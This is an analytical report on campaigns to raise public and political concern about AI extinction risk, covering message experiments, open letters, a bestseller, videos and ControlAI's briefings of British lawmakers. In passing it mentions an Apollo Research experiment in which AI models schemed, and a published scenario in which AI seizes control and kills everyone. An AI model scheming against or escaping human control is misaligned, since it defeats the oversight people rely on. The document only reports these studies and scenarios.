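The most active dispute about messages is whether campaigners should talk about extinction at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They want laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but think the public will demand such laws only because of harms that feel close to their own lives. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI.

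In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages drawn at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in between, so messages about large-scale dangers did not all do equally badly.

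Trippenbach and colleagues call this "experimental validation". The experiment uses random selection only to decide which messages appear together. Every participant saw messages on several themes, and there was no control group that saw no messages. The method produces a ranking, which would be the same whether all 18 messages made people far more likely to act or none had any effect. Other kinds of evidence support much of the rest of the argument.

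| Claim by Trippenbach and colleagues | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and children motivate people more than extinction | Ranking of 18 messages by 1,063 Americans | Shows preferences between messages, not their effects |
| Two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", are the easiest to mobilise | Survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which a statistical model sorted into 20 segments | No test of whether a message mobilises either group |
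| People push away reminders of death and can't relate to an AI takeover | Psychological research on other subjects | No direct test on AI, as the authors acknowledge |
| Warnings about extinction haven't made people interested in regulating AI | Google searches, which rose far more after news of suicides linked to chatbots | Searches aren't political support |
| Demand for action on present harms can produce laws that limit catastrophic risk | Comparison with the growth of environmental policy | Depends on what campaigners and lawmakers do next |

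The psychological claim is the most doubtful. Trippenbach and colleagues write that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message about extinction, but Roniger's fear article cut the share of readers who considered the risk extremely low by two-thirds, and Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines also raised concern. Most people can evidently think about the subject for the length of an article, although Roniger's readers found the fear article less credible than the hopeful one, so some may have resisted it.

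The ranking itself is easier to believe, since other studies found similar patterns. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought present harms were more likely than extinction, and extinction also came last in Social Change Lab's trial. So extinction messages seem to work better than no message, but people say that messages about jobs or children would move them more.

How a campaign should use this evidence depends on what it wants people to support. A parent alarmed by a message about chatbots may be satisfied with age limits on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that their strategy could stall there, but they hope the same anger will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also apply to more dangerous systems. Researchers could test whether concern carries over by showing random groups a message about jobs, children or extinction,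 then asking everyone about the same law on superintelligence. If the messages about jobs and children raised support for that law as much as the one about extinction, campaigners would lose little by leaving extinction out.

Talking about jobs also has a political drawback. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pooled experiments on more than 1,000 online videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for the Democratic Party more than videos on other topics did. The sample script predicted that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promised new jobs and free health care, paid for by companies and billionaires. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismissed the report as a Democratic messaging document. That is a fair description of the report's purpose, and a reason for anyone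 who needs Republican votes to be careful with its messages.

Campaigners may be able to combine everyday concerns with catastrophic risk. The most successful script in the Engagious groups began with jobs, children and privacy, went on to the Hugging Face incident, then raised catastrophe and proposed specific rules. Participants in the first round had supported those rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants the rules can leave out catastrophe. Campaigners for a worldwide halt still have to explain extinction, because none of the other harms would justify one.

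### Petitions, and two months later

The largest of these experiments tested political action as well as opinion. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy just before the 2024 American election. Some read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about the effects of AI and automation on the economy. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. A control group read no statement.

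In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants could then sign one of three petitions on Change.org, or none. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on their willingness to sign, and the other two reduced it by about 3 points.

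So a message about lost jobs, the theme that did best in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, made people want government action but didn't make them more willing to ask for it. This fits what the same researchers heard in their focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

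Almost 43% of participants told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition, and about 3% did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who said they would. Some of the loss was due to inconvenience, since the link came at the end of the survey and led to another website. But real campaigns also have to get people to click on links, and a study that only asks people whether they would sign could overestimate its results by a similar factor. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement changed how many people signed.

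About two months later they questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. They suggest that a statement like theirs brings a subject to mind only briefly, and that new information might have a longer-lasting effect. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had also given people other things to think about.

Some of the effect may have lasted until the follow-up. If the 2,991 people were split evenly among the groups, each group had about 750, and a comparison between two groups had a margin of error of about 5 points. The researchers would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect if it had lasted, but they could easily have missed half of it. Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, which is compatible with this result. None of the studies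 of extinction messages described here had a follow-up.

### Outside the survey

Survey participants read what they are given. Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and 41% made at least one mistake, although the statement was only three paragraphs long and they were being paid. People who see a campaign's post on their phones can ignore it. If only one in ten read it properly, an effect of 6.7 points among readers becomes 0.67 points among everyone who saw it.

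Audiences will also hear counterarguments. The first round of the AI Impacts poll printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate of disaster while 7 raised it. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans, in which a positive message about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulating it. An optimistic script that promised cures and cheap food did not impress participants in the Engagious groups, but AI companies can afford to commission a more persuasive one.

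A fair test would therefore show people both sides, as a public debate does. Soares's audience at Harvard heard counterarguments and still became more worried on average. That is mildly encouraging for campaigners, although Soares was there to answer the counterarguments.

Measuring action also takes far more people than measuring opinion. The table gives each group's approximate size and the margin of error for a percentage from one group, assuming equal groups where researchers didn't publish the sizes.

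| Study | People per group | Margin of error | Comparison with people who saw no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 25 | 20 points | No |
| AI Impacts | 45 | 15 points | No, but one group read about music |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 50 | 14 points | No |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | 10 points | No |
| Roniger | 300 | 6 points | Yes |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 750 to 1,200 | 3 to 4 points | Yes |
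| Battiston and colleagues | 2,650 to 3,304 | 2 points | Yes |

Suppose a very good message raised the share of people who sign a petition from 3% to 4%. That would be a third more signatures, but a researcher would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few academics can pay for that many. A campaign with a large mailing list could run this test almost for free by sending one version of an appeal to a random half of its subscribers and another version to the rest. It would learn which message gets supporters to act, though not which one works on people who have never thought about AI.

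## Open letters, books and videos: reach, cost and effect

Experiments test a message on people who have agreed to read it, but campaigners who use open letters, books and videos have to find an audience. AI safety campaigners have become fairly good at this. They have collected signatures from Nobel laureates, put a book on the bestseller lists and made videos that cost about a cent per minute watched. They have much more evidence of reach than of effect. The best count of people who acted comes from ControlAI. About 30,000 people have used its online tools to write to lawmakers in the United States and Britain.

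### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The letter was "widely publicized", according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), but Silicon Valley did not heed it. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

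The extinction statement that followed in May was a single sentence with no specific request, so a company head could agree with it and go on building AI. The Center for AI Safety wanted to make it easier for people to voice their worst fears about AI, and to show how many experts shared them. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, and researchers from Chinese and Russian institutions.

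The Future of Life Institute demanded much more in the third letter, in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the three company heads who had signed in May 2023, were not among the signatories at its launch. But the letter attracted people who rarely agree. The launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

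AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day. The Future of Life Institute reported 15,000 that evening, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000. A more recent figure on the institute's website, 134,015, appears to belong to this letter. Most of the later signatories must have been members of the public, but the famous ones got the press coverage. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry and Bannon near the top, as did the AFP and Semafor stories.

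Politicians cited both 2023 letters within months. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarmist statements, but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention. They called for an international summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union address that September. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in October, shortly before he hosted a summit on AI safety.

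The extinction statement gave leaders a sentence they could safely repeat, but it's much less clear that it changed what they did. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement came out. The statement didn't visibly alarm the public either, since concern about extinction fell slightly in YouGov's polls during 2023. A leader who quoted the 2025 letter would be endorsing a ban, which is a much bigger step than calling the risk of extinction a priority.

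### A bestseller about extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argued that building superintelligence with anything like today's techniques would kill everyone on Earth. According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, the book reached number 7 on The New York Times' combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 in hardcover nonfiction. One reader of that post noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and wondered what the ranking meant. A bestseller list ranks a book against other books that week, so it gives only a rough idea of sales. Before publication, another reader reported that the book had about 5,000 pre-orders and that 20,000 more would make it number one.

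MIRI (2025) did not give total sales in its account of the launch, but said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI spent about $7.1 million that year on all its work and had about seven people in communications. It meant the book to raise the alarm and never expected to make money from it.

The launch also got the authors onto popular programmes, including Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts. MIRI says these appearances drew millions of views, so the interviews probably reached far more people than the book did. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but members who disliked it had little reason to say so. MIRI itself wrote that it was not yet clear how much of this would lead to action.

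Donations are a more concrete sign of interest. At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 195 of the 350 donors were new and gave 38% of the money. Some would surely have given without the book, since any organisation can gain supporters in six years. The fundraiser fell short of its $6 million target, but early in 2026 one donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz is the main source of money for the field's largest funder, so his gift matters more than its size suggests, whatever prompted it.

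Journalists were divided. The New Yorker and The Guardian listed the book among the year's best, while Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read". Collier's *More Was Possible* called it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", and said they never fully explained its premises. Someone who wrote another introduction to AI risk thought the book should have been at least 20% longer, because newcomers need somebody to explain the problem step by step.

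### Whether the field let the book down

Some supporters blamed the AI safety community for the book's limited impact. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the title could have started a national debate, but that the community had stopped the momentum by adding qualifications. The commenter wanted everyone to join in the alarm first and discuss the details once a pause had entered the Overton window. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi more modestly asked people who think smaller measures would do more good to say so, but to add that they would also support the larger demand.

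*The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post defending the book, describes three complaints from inside the field: that the authors exaggerated, that their overconfidence would damage everyone's credibility, and that the most visible view would now be the most simplistic one. The post calls the charge of exaggeration plainly false, because years of consistent writing show that the authors literally believe their title. It treats the worry about simplistic views more sympathetically, but points out that the book's claim is narrower than it sounds. The authors don't say that superintelligence is coming soon, and they allow that less powerful AI could be useful in medicine.

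Many critics, however, disagreed with the argument itself. *The title is reasonable* lists several of their objections. An AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them alive because doing so would take few resources. Researchers might use weaker, closely controlled AI systems to help make stronger ones safe. People might also be able to keep making a takeover harder, so that there would be no single point at which humanity lost. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* tentatively supported the book but argued that AI far short of superintelligence posed substantial risk, so it disagreed with the book in many places. From outside the field, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence.

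The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was one of the critics under pressure to put disagreements aside. In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he agreed that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. But he rejected the view, which he had seen on Twitter, that people should be "uniting rather than disagreeing".

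The critics have the better case. Soares asks people to say what they really believe about AI, and someone who believes the danger is serious but survivable would go against that advice by endorsing the book's title. The criticism probably did little damage either, because most people who saw the book in a shop had never visited the forums where much of the criticism appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observed that moderates and MIRI each sincerely hold their position and also happen to think it makes better publicity, and the sales of one book aren't enough to show which side is right.

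### A scenario that reached the vice president

*AI 2027* presents the danger as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it free online in April 2025, five months before the book. It describes, month by month, how an American company automates its own research and builds superintelligence while racing against China. Readers can choose an ending in which the race continues and AI kills everyone, or one in which the company slows down and people keep control.

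In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests, a reference to Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*. Few pieces of outreach have such clear evidence of reaching a very senior official. But when Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China might not pause too. *AI 2027* describes the race with China as a cause of the disaster, but a reader who already sees China as the main threat can take the same story as a reason to go faster.

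AI in Context, the video channel run by 80,000 Hours, made a film about *AI 2027* for $126,000, including staff time. An estimate of 36 views per dollar implies that the film had about 4.5 million views by September 2025. One critic of Yudkowsky tentatively thought that *AI 2027* had done more than the book to change how the public saw AI risk, but nobody has measured this.

### What a dollar of video buys

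Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made what they believed was the first public attempt to compare such projects by cost. They start with the number of minutes people spend watching a channel, then multiply this by three weights for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Q*ₐ × *Q*f × *Q*m

*Q*ₐ is the quality of the audience. A random person from anywhere in the world counts as 1, and someone with more money or influence counts for more. *Q*f is fidelity, meaning how well the video conveys its message compared with an average Robert Miles video. A video has a fidelity of 0.5 if you would trade two minutes of it for one minute of Miles. *Q*m is how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants said, from −1 for the opposite message to 1 for a perfect match. Dividing the total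 by the channel's cost gives a score per dollar. Abramovitch and Austin include the value of unpaid work in the cost and subtract any advertising income.

One reader, William Kiely, worked through the unweighted part for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence. It had 507,000 views, and he assumed that the average viewer watched a third of it:

507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

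4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

The $20,000 was a prize the film had won, and Kiely wasn't sure it covered the cost. If the film cost $40,000, the score would be 114.

Good channels scored 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Austin estimated that a dollar would buy about 8 unweighted minutes of YouTube advertising, or 10 minutes if a campaign paid people the average world wage to watch. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses a figure of about 120 unweighted minutes per dollar to justify paying twenty new video makers for three months. On these numbers, a good channel holds attention for far less money than advertising, though the average for channels leaves out people who start one and give up.

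The weights can move a channel from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Michael Trazzi, the activist who went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's offices, also posts clips about AI on TikTok. In the comments on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, he reported 4.15 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $26,000, or 160 per dollar. Abramovitch and Austin had given his clips a combined weight of 0.1, which makes the score 16. Trazzi thought the weights should be 3 for audience, 0.9 for fidelity and 0.75 for message. Multiplied together, these come to about 2 and raise the score to 323, higher than most good channels. Another commenter found a fidelity of 0.9 implausible for people scrolling through TikTok, so Trazzi halved that weight, which lowered the score to 162.

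Errors in the data can matter more than the weights. Abramovitch and Austin first estimated that Miles had spent $1 million over ten years to get 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles replied that his channel had 46.4 million, that his grants were about $300,000, and that the estimate had left out his popular appearances on the channel Computerphile. The table applies two of Abramovitch and Austin's audience weights to each set of figures, the 12 they gave Miles and the 4 they gave the animated channel Rational Animations. It leaves the other two weights at 1.

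| What is counted | Assumed cost | Minutes per dollar | Score with weight 12 | Score with weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles's channel, first estimate | $1 million | 32 | 379 | 126 |
| Miles's channel, his own figure | $1 million | 46 | 557 | 186 |
| Miles's channel, his own figure | $300,000 | 155 | 1,856 | 619 |
| Miles's channel and Computerphile | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 | 1,916 |

The corrections raise the score fifteenfold, while the choice between the two weights changes it only threefold. The highest figure is an overestimate because it includes Computerphile's viewers but not its costs, and assigns no cost to Miles's unpaid years.

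The high weight for Miles's audience came from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people, mostly at a San Francisco workspace and a regular social evening, to name an AI safety YouTuber. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. This is good evidence that his videos recruit researchers, but a campaign to persuade voters in Ohio would probably need to weight audiences quite differently.

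A ranking also depends on whether minutes are the right thing to count. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, although the second group would watch for more minutes in total. Michael Dickens ranked the channels again without the quality weights, first by views per dollar and then by a score that gives equal importance to views and minutes, where 1 is roughly average.

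| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score | Rank on combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 0.85 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 | 3 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 | 4 |
| AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 | 8 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 | 9 |
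| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 | 10 |

Dickens used the original, uncorrected data. Trazzi pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's podcast had only about 1 million of the 17 million views credited to it, which would cut its views per dollar from 35 to 2. Rational Animations does badly in every version of the figures because it spent $4.4 million. The host of Doom Debates objected that a young channel pays its costs early and gains most of its audience later.

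AI in Context and AI Species do well on both of Dickens's measures, so a donor can be fairly confident that they hold attention cheaply. Finer distinctions are of little use to a donor. Abramovitch and Austin didn't want their estimate to cause large shifts in funding.

### Watching, believing and writing to a lawmaker

One reader compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out. The charity counts nets because they prevent malaria, and researchers have measured how much. Nobody has similarly measured what viewer-minutes of AI videos achieve. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

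Existential Risk Observatory has tried to estimate how many people's minds it has changed instead. Its founder estimated in a comment that its newspaper articles had persuaded about 1.8 million people, assuming that 22% of readers change their minds and stay convinced. That would require about 8 million readers. The 22% came from the group's surveys. He admitted that his reader numbers might be too high. They came mostly from newspapers' circulation figures, which include people who may not have read the articles.

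People who choose to watch an hour about AI risk are also more likely to be worried already. Dickens suggested that a channel could partly correct for this by giving less weight to views from its subscribers and more to a video that reaches far beyond its usual audience. Another commenter thought the best argument for TikTok was that a clip may be the only thing about AI safety that someone sees, while a long podcast mostly entertains people who already agree. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, replied in effect that short clips rarely lead anyone to act. He estimated that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip, which suggests that they agree.

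ControlAI's work with video makers gives a closer measure of whether viewers act. The channel Siliconversations made a video entirely about emailing one's representatives, and Trazzi reported that it led to 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A ControlAI video with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, produced far fewer emails. Trazzi attributed the difference to Siliconversations asking relentlessly, while other videos discuss AI risk in general and leave a link below the video.

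ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reports that from December 2024 to January 2026 the group had 18 media publications and 14 videos with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. Over the same period, more than 30,000 people used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or about five each. An American who writes once to both senators and a representative sends three messages, so the number of people is a better guide to public support than the number of messages. If the senders of the 2,000 Siliconversations emails also averaged five, about 400 people wrote, or one for every 200 views.

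If the 160,000 messages were spread evenly over the 650 members of the House of Commons and the 535 voting members of Congress, each would have received about 135, or roughly ten a month. A busy congressional office could easily overlook that, but an MP who hears from ten constituents a month about extinction might agree to a meeting. The senders aren't a representative sample of voters, since they had to see an advertisement or video, care about it and follow the link. This matters less to a lawmaker than to a pollster, because people who bother to write may also base their vote on the issue.

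These totals don't show how many people would have written anyway, or whether any lawmaker acted differently as a result. ControlAI could find out by paying to promote a video in a random half of constituencies. If more people wrote from those constituencies than from the rest, and their MPs were then more willing to be briefed, ControlAI could attribute the difference to the video.

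## Briefing lawmakers: the campaigns and their results

ControlAI has persuaded far more British politicians to sign a statement about extinction than its early advisers thought possible. By May 2026 it had 125 signatures, and that September more than 70 MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords) asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence. The government refused, and none of ControlAI's proposals has become law. At least two older campaigns recruited MPs just as efficiently, although ControlAI's allies rank it among the fastest campaigns in recent British politics.

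### From a cold email to a signature

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez, explains how the group works, starting with an unsolicited email. She first looked for politicians already interested in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Writing to politicians without an introduction took little effort, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. When someone doesn't answer, she keeps writing, because a busy politician may reply only to whatever is at the top of the inbox. Nobody has been angry with her for this, and some have thanked her.

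A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two staff members usually give it. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for tasks such as writing a speech. MPs have three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Several politicians said they often heard from technology companies about AI's benefits and were glad to hear about the risks from someone else. They also liked being able to ask "silly questions".

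García Martínez begins by showing politicians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its list of signatories, so that she doesn't have to prove on her own authority that AI could cause extinction. Some politicians are surprised to see the heads of the companies building AI on the list, and one remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explains that the signatories are worried because engineers train an AI system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so even its makers don't fully understand it. She describes an experiment by Apollo Research in which AI models schemed, and hands out newspaper articles, which politicians often ask to keep. She also cites a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them.

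Some listeners doubt the warnings. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project. García Martínez suggests asking such people whether boards always prevent harm. Others suspect that company heads are exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investors, and she answers that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

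Finally, ControlAI asks the politician to sign its campaign statement publicly. Politicians are usually too polite to say that a meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez pays more attention to actions, such as signing the statement, introducing her to a colleague or offering to host an event, than to compliments. She also learned to suggest next steps earlier in the meeting, after one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what a single politician could do. ControlAI later asks those who sign to speak publicly and raise the subject in Parliament.

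### What a signature shows

When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes thought they might be right, but ControlAI kept the word, and some people did sign the statement.

The wording of ControlAI's statement probably made it easier for politicians to sign. It opens by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. A politician who thinks extinction is far-fetched could truthfully agree that these people said so, and the rest of the statement doesn't mention extinction. ControlAI hasn't shown how many politicians would sign a sentence saying that AI could kill everyone.

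A signature shows that a politician is willing to be publicly associated with a warning about extinction, but not that they expect a catastrophe or would vote against their party to prevent one. It still makes it easier for the next politician to sign, and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists people whom colleagues are likely to take seriously, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

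Signers can also disagree about how to respond to the danger. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat and introducing guardrails, but she first mentioned "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". British investment needn't bring superintelligence closer and could pay for safer systems, but some critics of outreach worry that politicians who learn how powerful AI could be will want more of it for their own country.

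### How many signed, and how many needed a meeting

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by the forum user lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest account of the results. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some ControlAI staff. ControlAI could also comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

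As of 5 May 2026, 93 of the 125 signers sat at Westminster, split almost equally between MPs and peers. So about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed. The other 32 signers sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which can't pass AI laws for the whole UK.

ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. If nearly all the meetings were with one such politician each, about 78 people signed after a briefing, and the other 47 or so signed without a briefing or before theirs started. The authors attribute only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. So perhaps 40 politicians, nearly a third of the total, signed for some other reason, such as an email from ControlAI or a conversation with a colleague.

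ControlAI can see those 40 as a success, because it hopes awareness will start to spread between politicians without its help. They also make the 48.5% a poor measure of how many minds the briefings changed, since some who signed after a briefing might have signed anyway.

The rate has risen over time. In May 2025, after briefing just over 70 parliamentarians, García Martínez reported that one in three, or about 24, had signed. If 78 of the first 160 had signed a year later, the next 90 or so meetings produced about 54 signatures, a rate of 60%. Practice may have improved the pitch, and a longer list of names probably reassured people. Some of the increase could also come from politicians who heard the briefing before May 2025 but took months to sign.

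New signatures seem to have slowed since then. The total passed 100 in December 2025, according to California Insider, when ControlAI's founder said more lawmakers were joining every week. It grew by about five a month until May. At the end of July, Ahmed still put it at "more than 125". Sobel, the Labour MP who has done the most to take the campaign into the House of Commons, used almost the same figure after a new government took office. ControlAI may have signed up most of the politicians who were easy to persuade. It had also begun asking its supporters to do more than sign, which is a better use of its time if they agree.

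### The kill switch, the ban and the letter

ControlAI's supporters have since taken further steps in Parliament, and the House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer called superintelligence an extinction threat and asked for a prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another speaker called national security perhaps the most pressing issue, but gave deepfake images and fraud as examples of misuse. Debates like these put arguments on the record without committing the government to act.

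With ControlAI's help, Alex Sobel drafted an amendment to a government bill on cyber security and tabled it in March. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of the AI systems in them, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular drills. The government would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

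Computer Weekly called the amendment a "kill switch". It was more modest than ControlAI's goal of preventing superintelligence, since it would take effect only after something had gone wrong and could shut down only computers in Britain. Eleven other MPs from several parties joined as sponsors. At most about a quarter of the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement sponsored it.

The Commons reached the amendment on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the Labour MP Melanie Ward supported it in a speech that warned of AI systems acting outside human control. She also wanted Britain to be a world leader in AI, and argued that a kill switch would give the country more sovereignty. The minister replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a threat to their networks endangered national security. For example, the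 government could order an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. He declined the amendment but encouraged its supporters to work with the government.

MPs never voted on Sobel's amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three changes that did go to a vote that day. The Commons rejected all of them by at least 84 votes, so Sobel's would almost certainly have lost too. The bill then passed the Commons without it.

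Sobel returned on 8 September with a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wrote the text with support from a parliamentary lawyer, and the bill would also restrict precursors to superintelligence and start work towards an international agreement. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The same day, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government wouldn't support the bill but was considering narrower measures against national security risks.

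Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, to support the ban and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signers included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, for 13 November.

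| Public step | Date | Who took it | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the campaign statement | By May 2026 | 93 MPs and peers, and 32 members of devolved legislatures | Binding rules that the government had promised |
| Sponsoring the amendment | From March 2026 | 12 MPs | Power to shut down AI in an emergency |
| Signing the letter to the prime minister | September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | A ban on superintelligence and an international agreement |

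The letter is much better evidence of commitment than the original statement. Its signers asked for what ControlAI actually wants, and the Labour MPs among them were asking their own leader to support a bill that the government opposed. If all the signers came from the 93 Westminster supporters, about three-quarters of that group were willing to endorse a ban, but the share is lower if the letter attracted new people. Signing a letter is also easier than losing a ministerial job or voting against one's party, and the signers haven't yet had to do either over Sobel's proposals.

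### A comparison with eight other campaigns

It is hard to judge 125 signatures in 16 months without knowing what similar campaigns achieved. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it as the fastest or nearly the fastest, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The authors chose the eight for their variety. All were relatively successful, which makes the comparison demanding, but many of the figures don't measure the same thing.

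Greenpeace, for example, counts 223,737 pledges from voters. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary groups that it has supported over 40 years. The closest matches are Zero Hour, which asks politicians to support a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the EU. The table recalculates the results for these and two other campaigns by dividing the number of signers by the number of months, then by the number of staff who worked with politicians.

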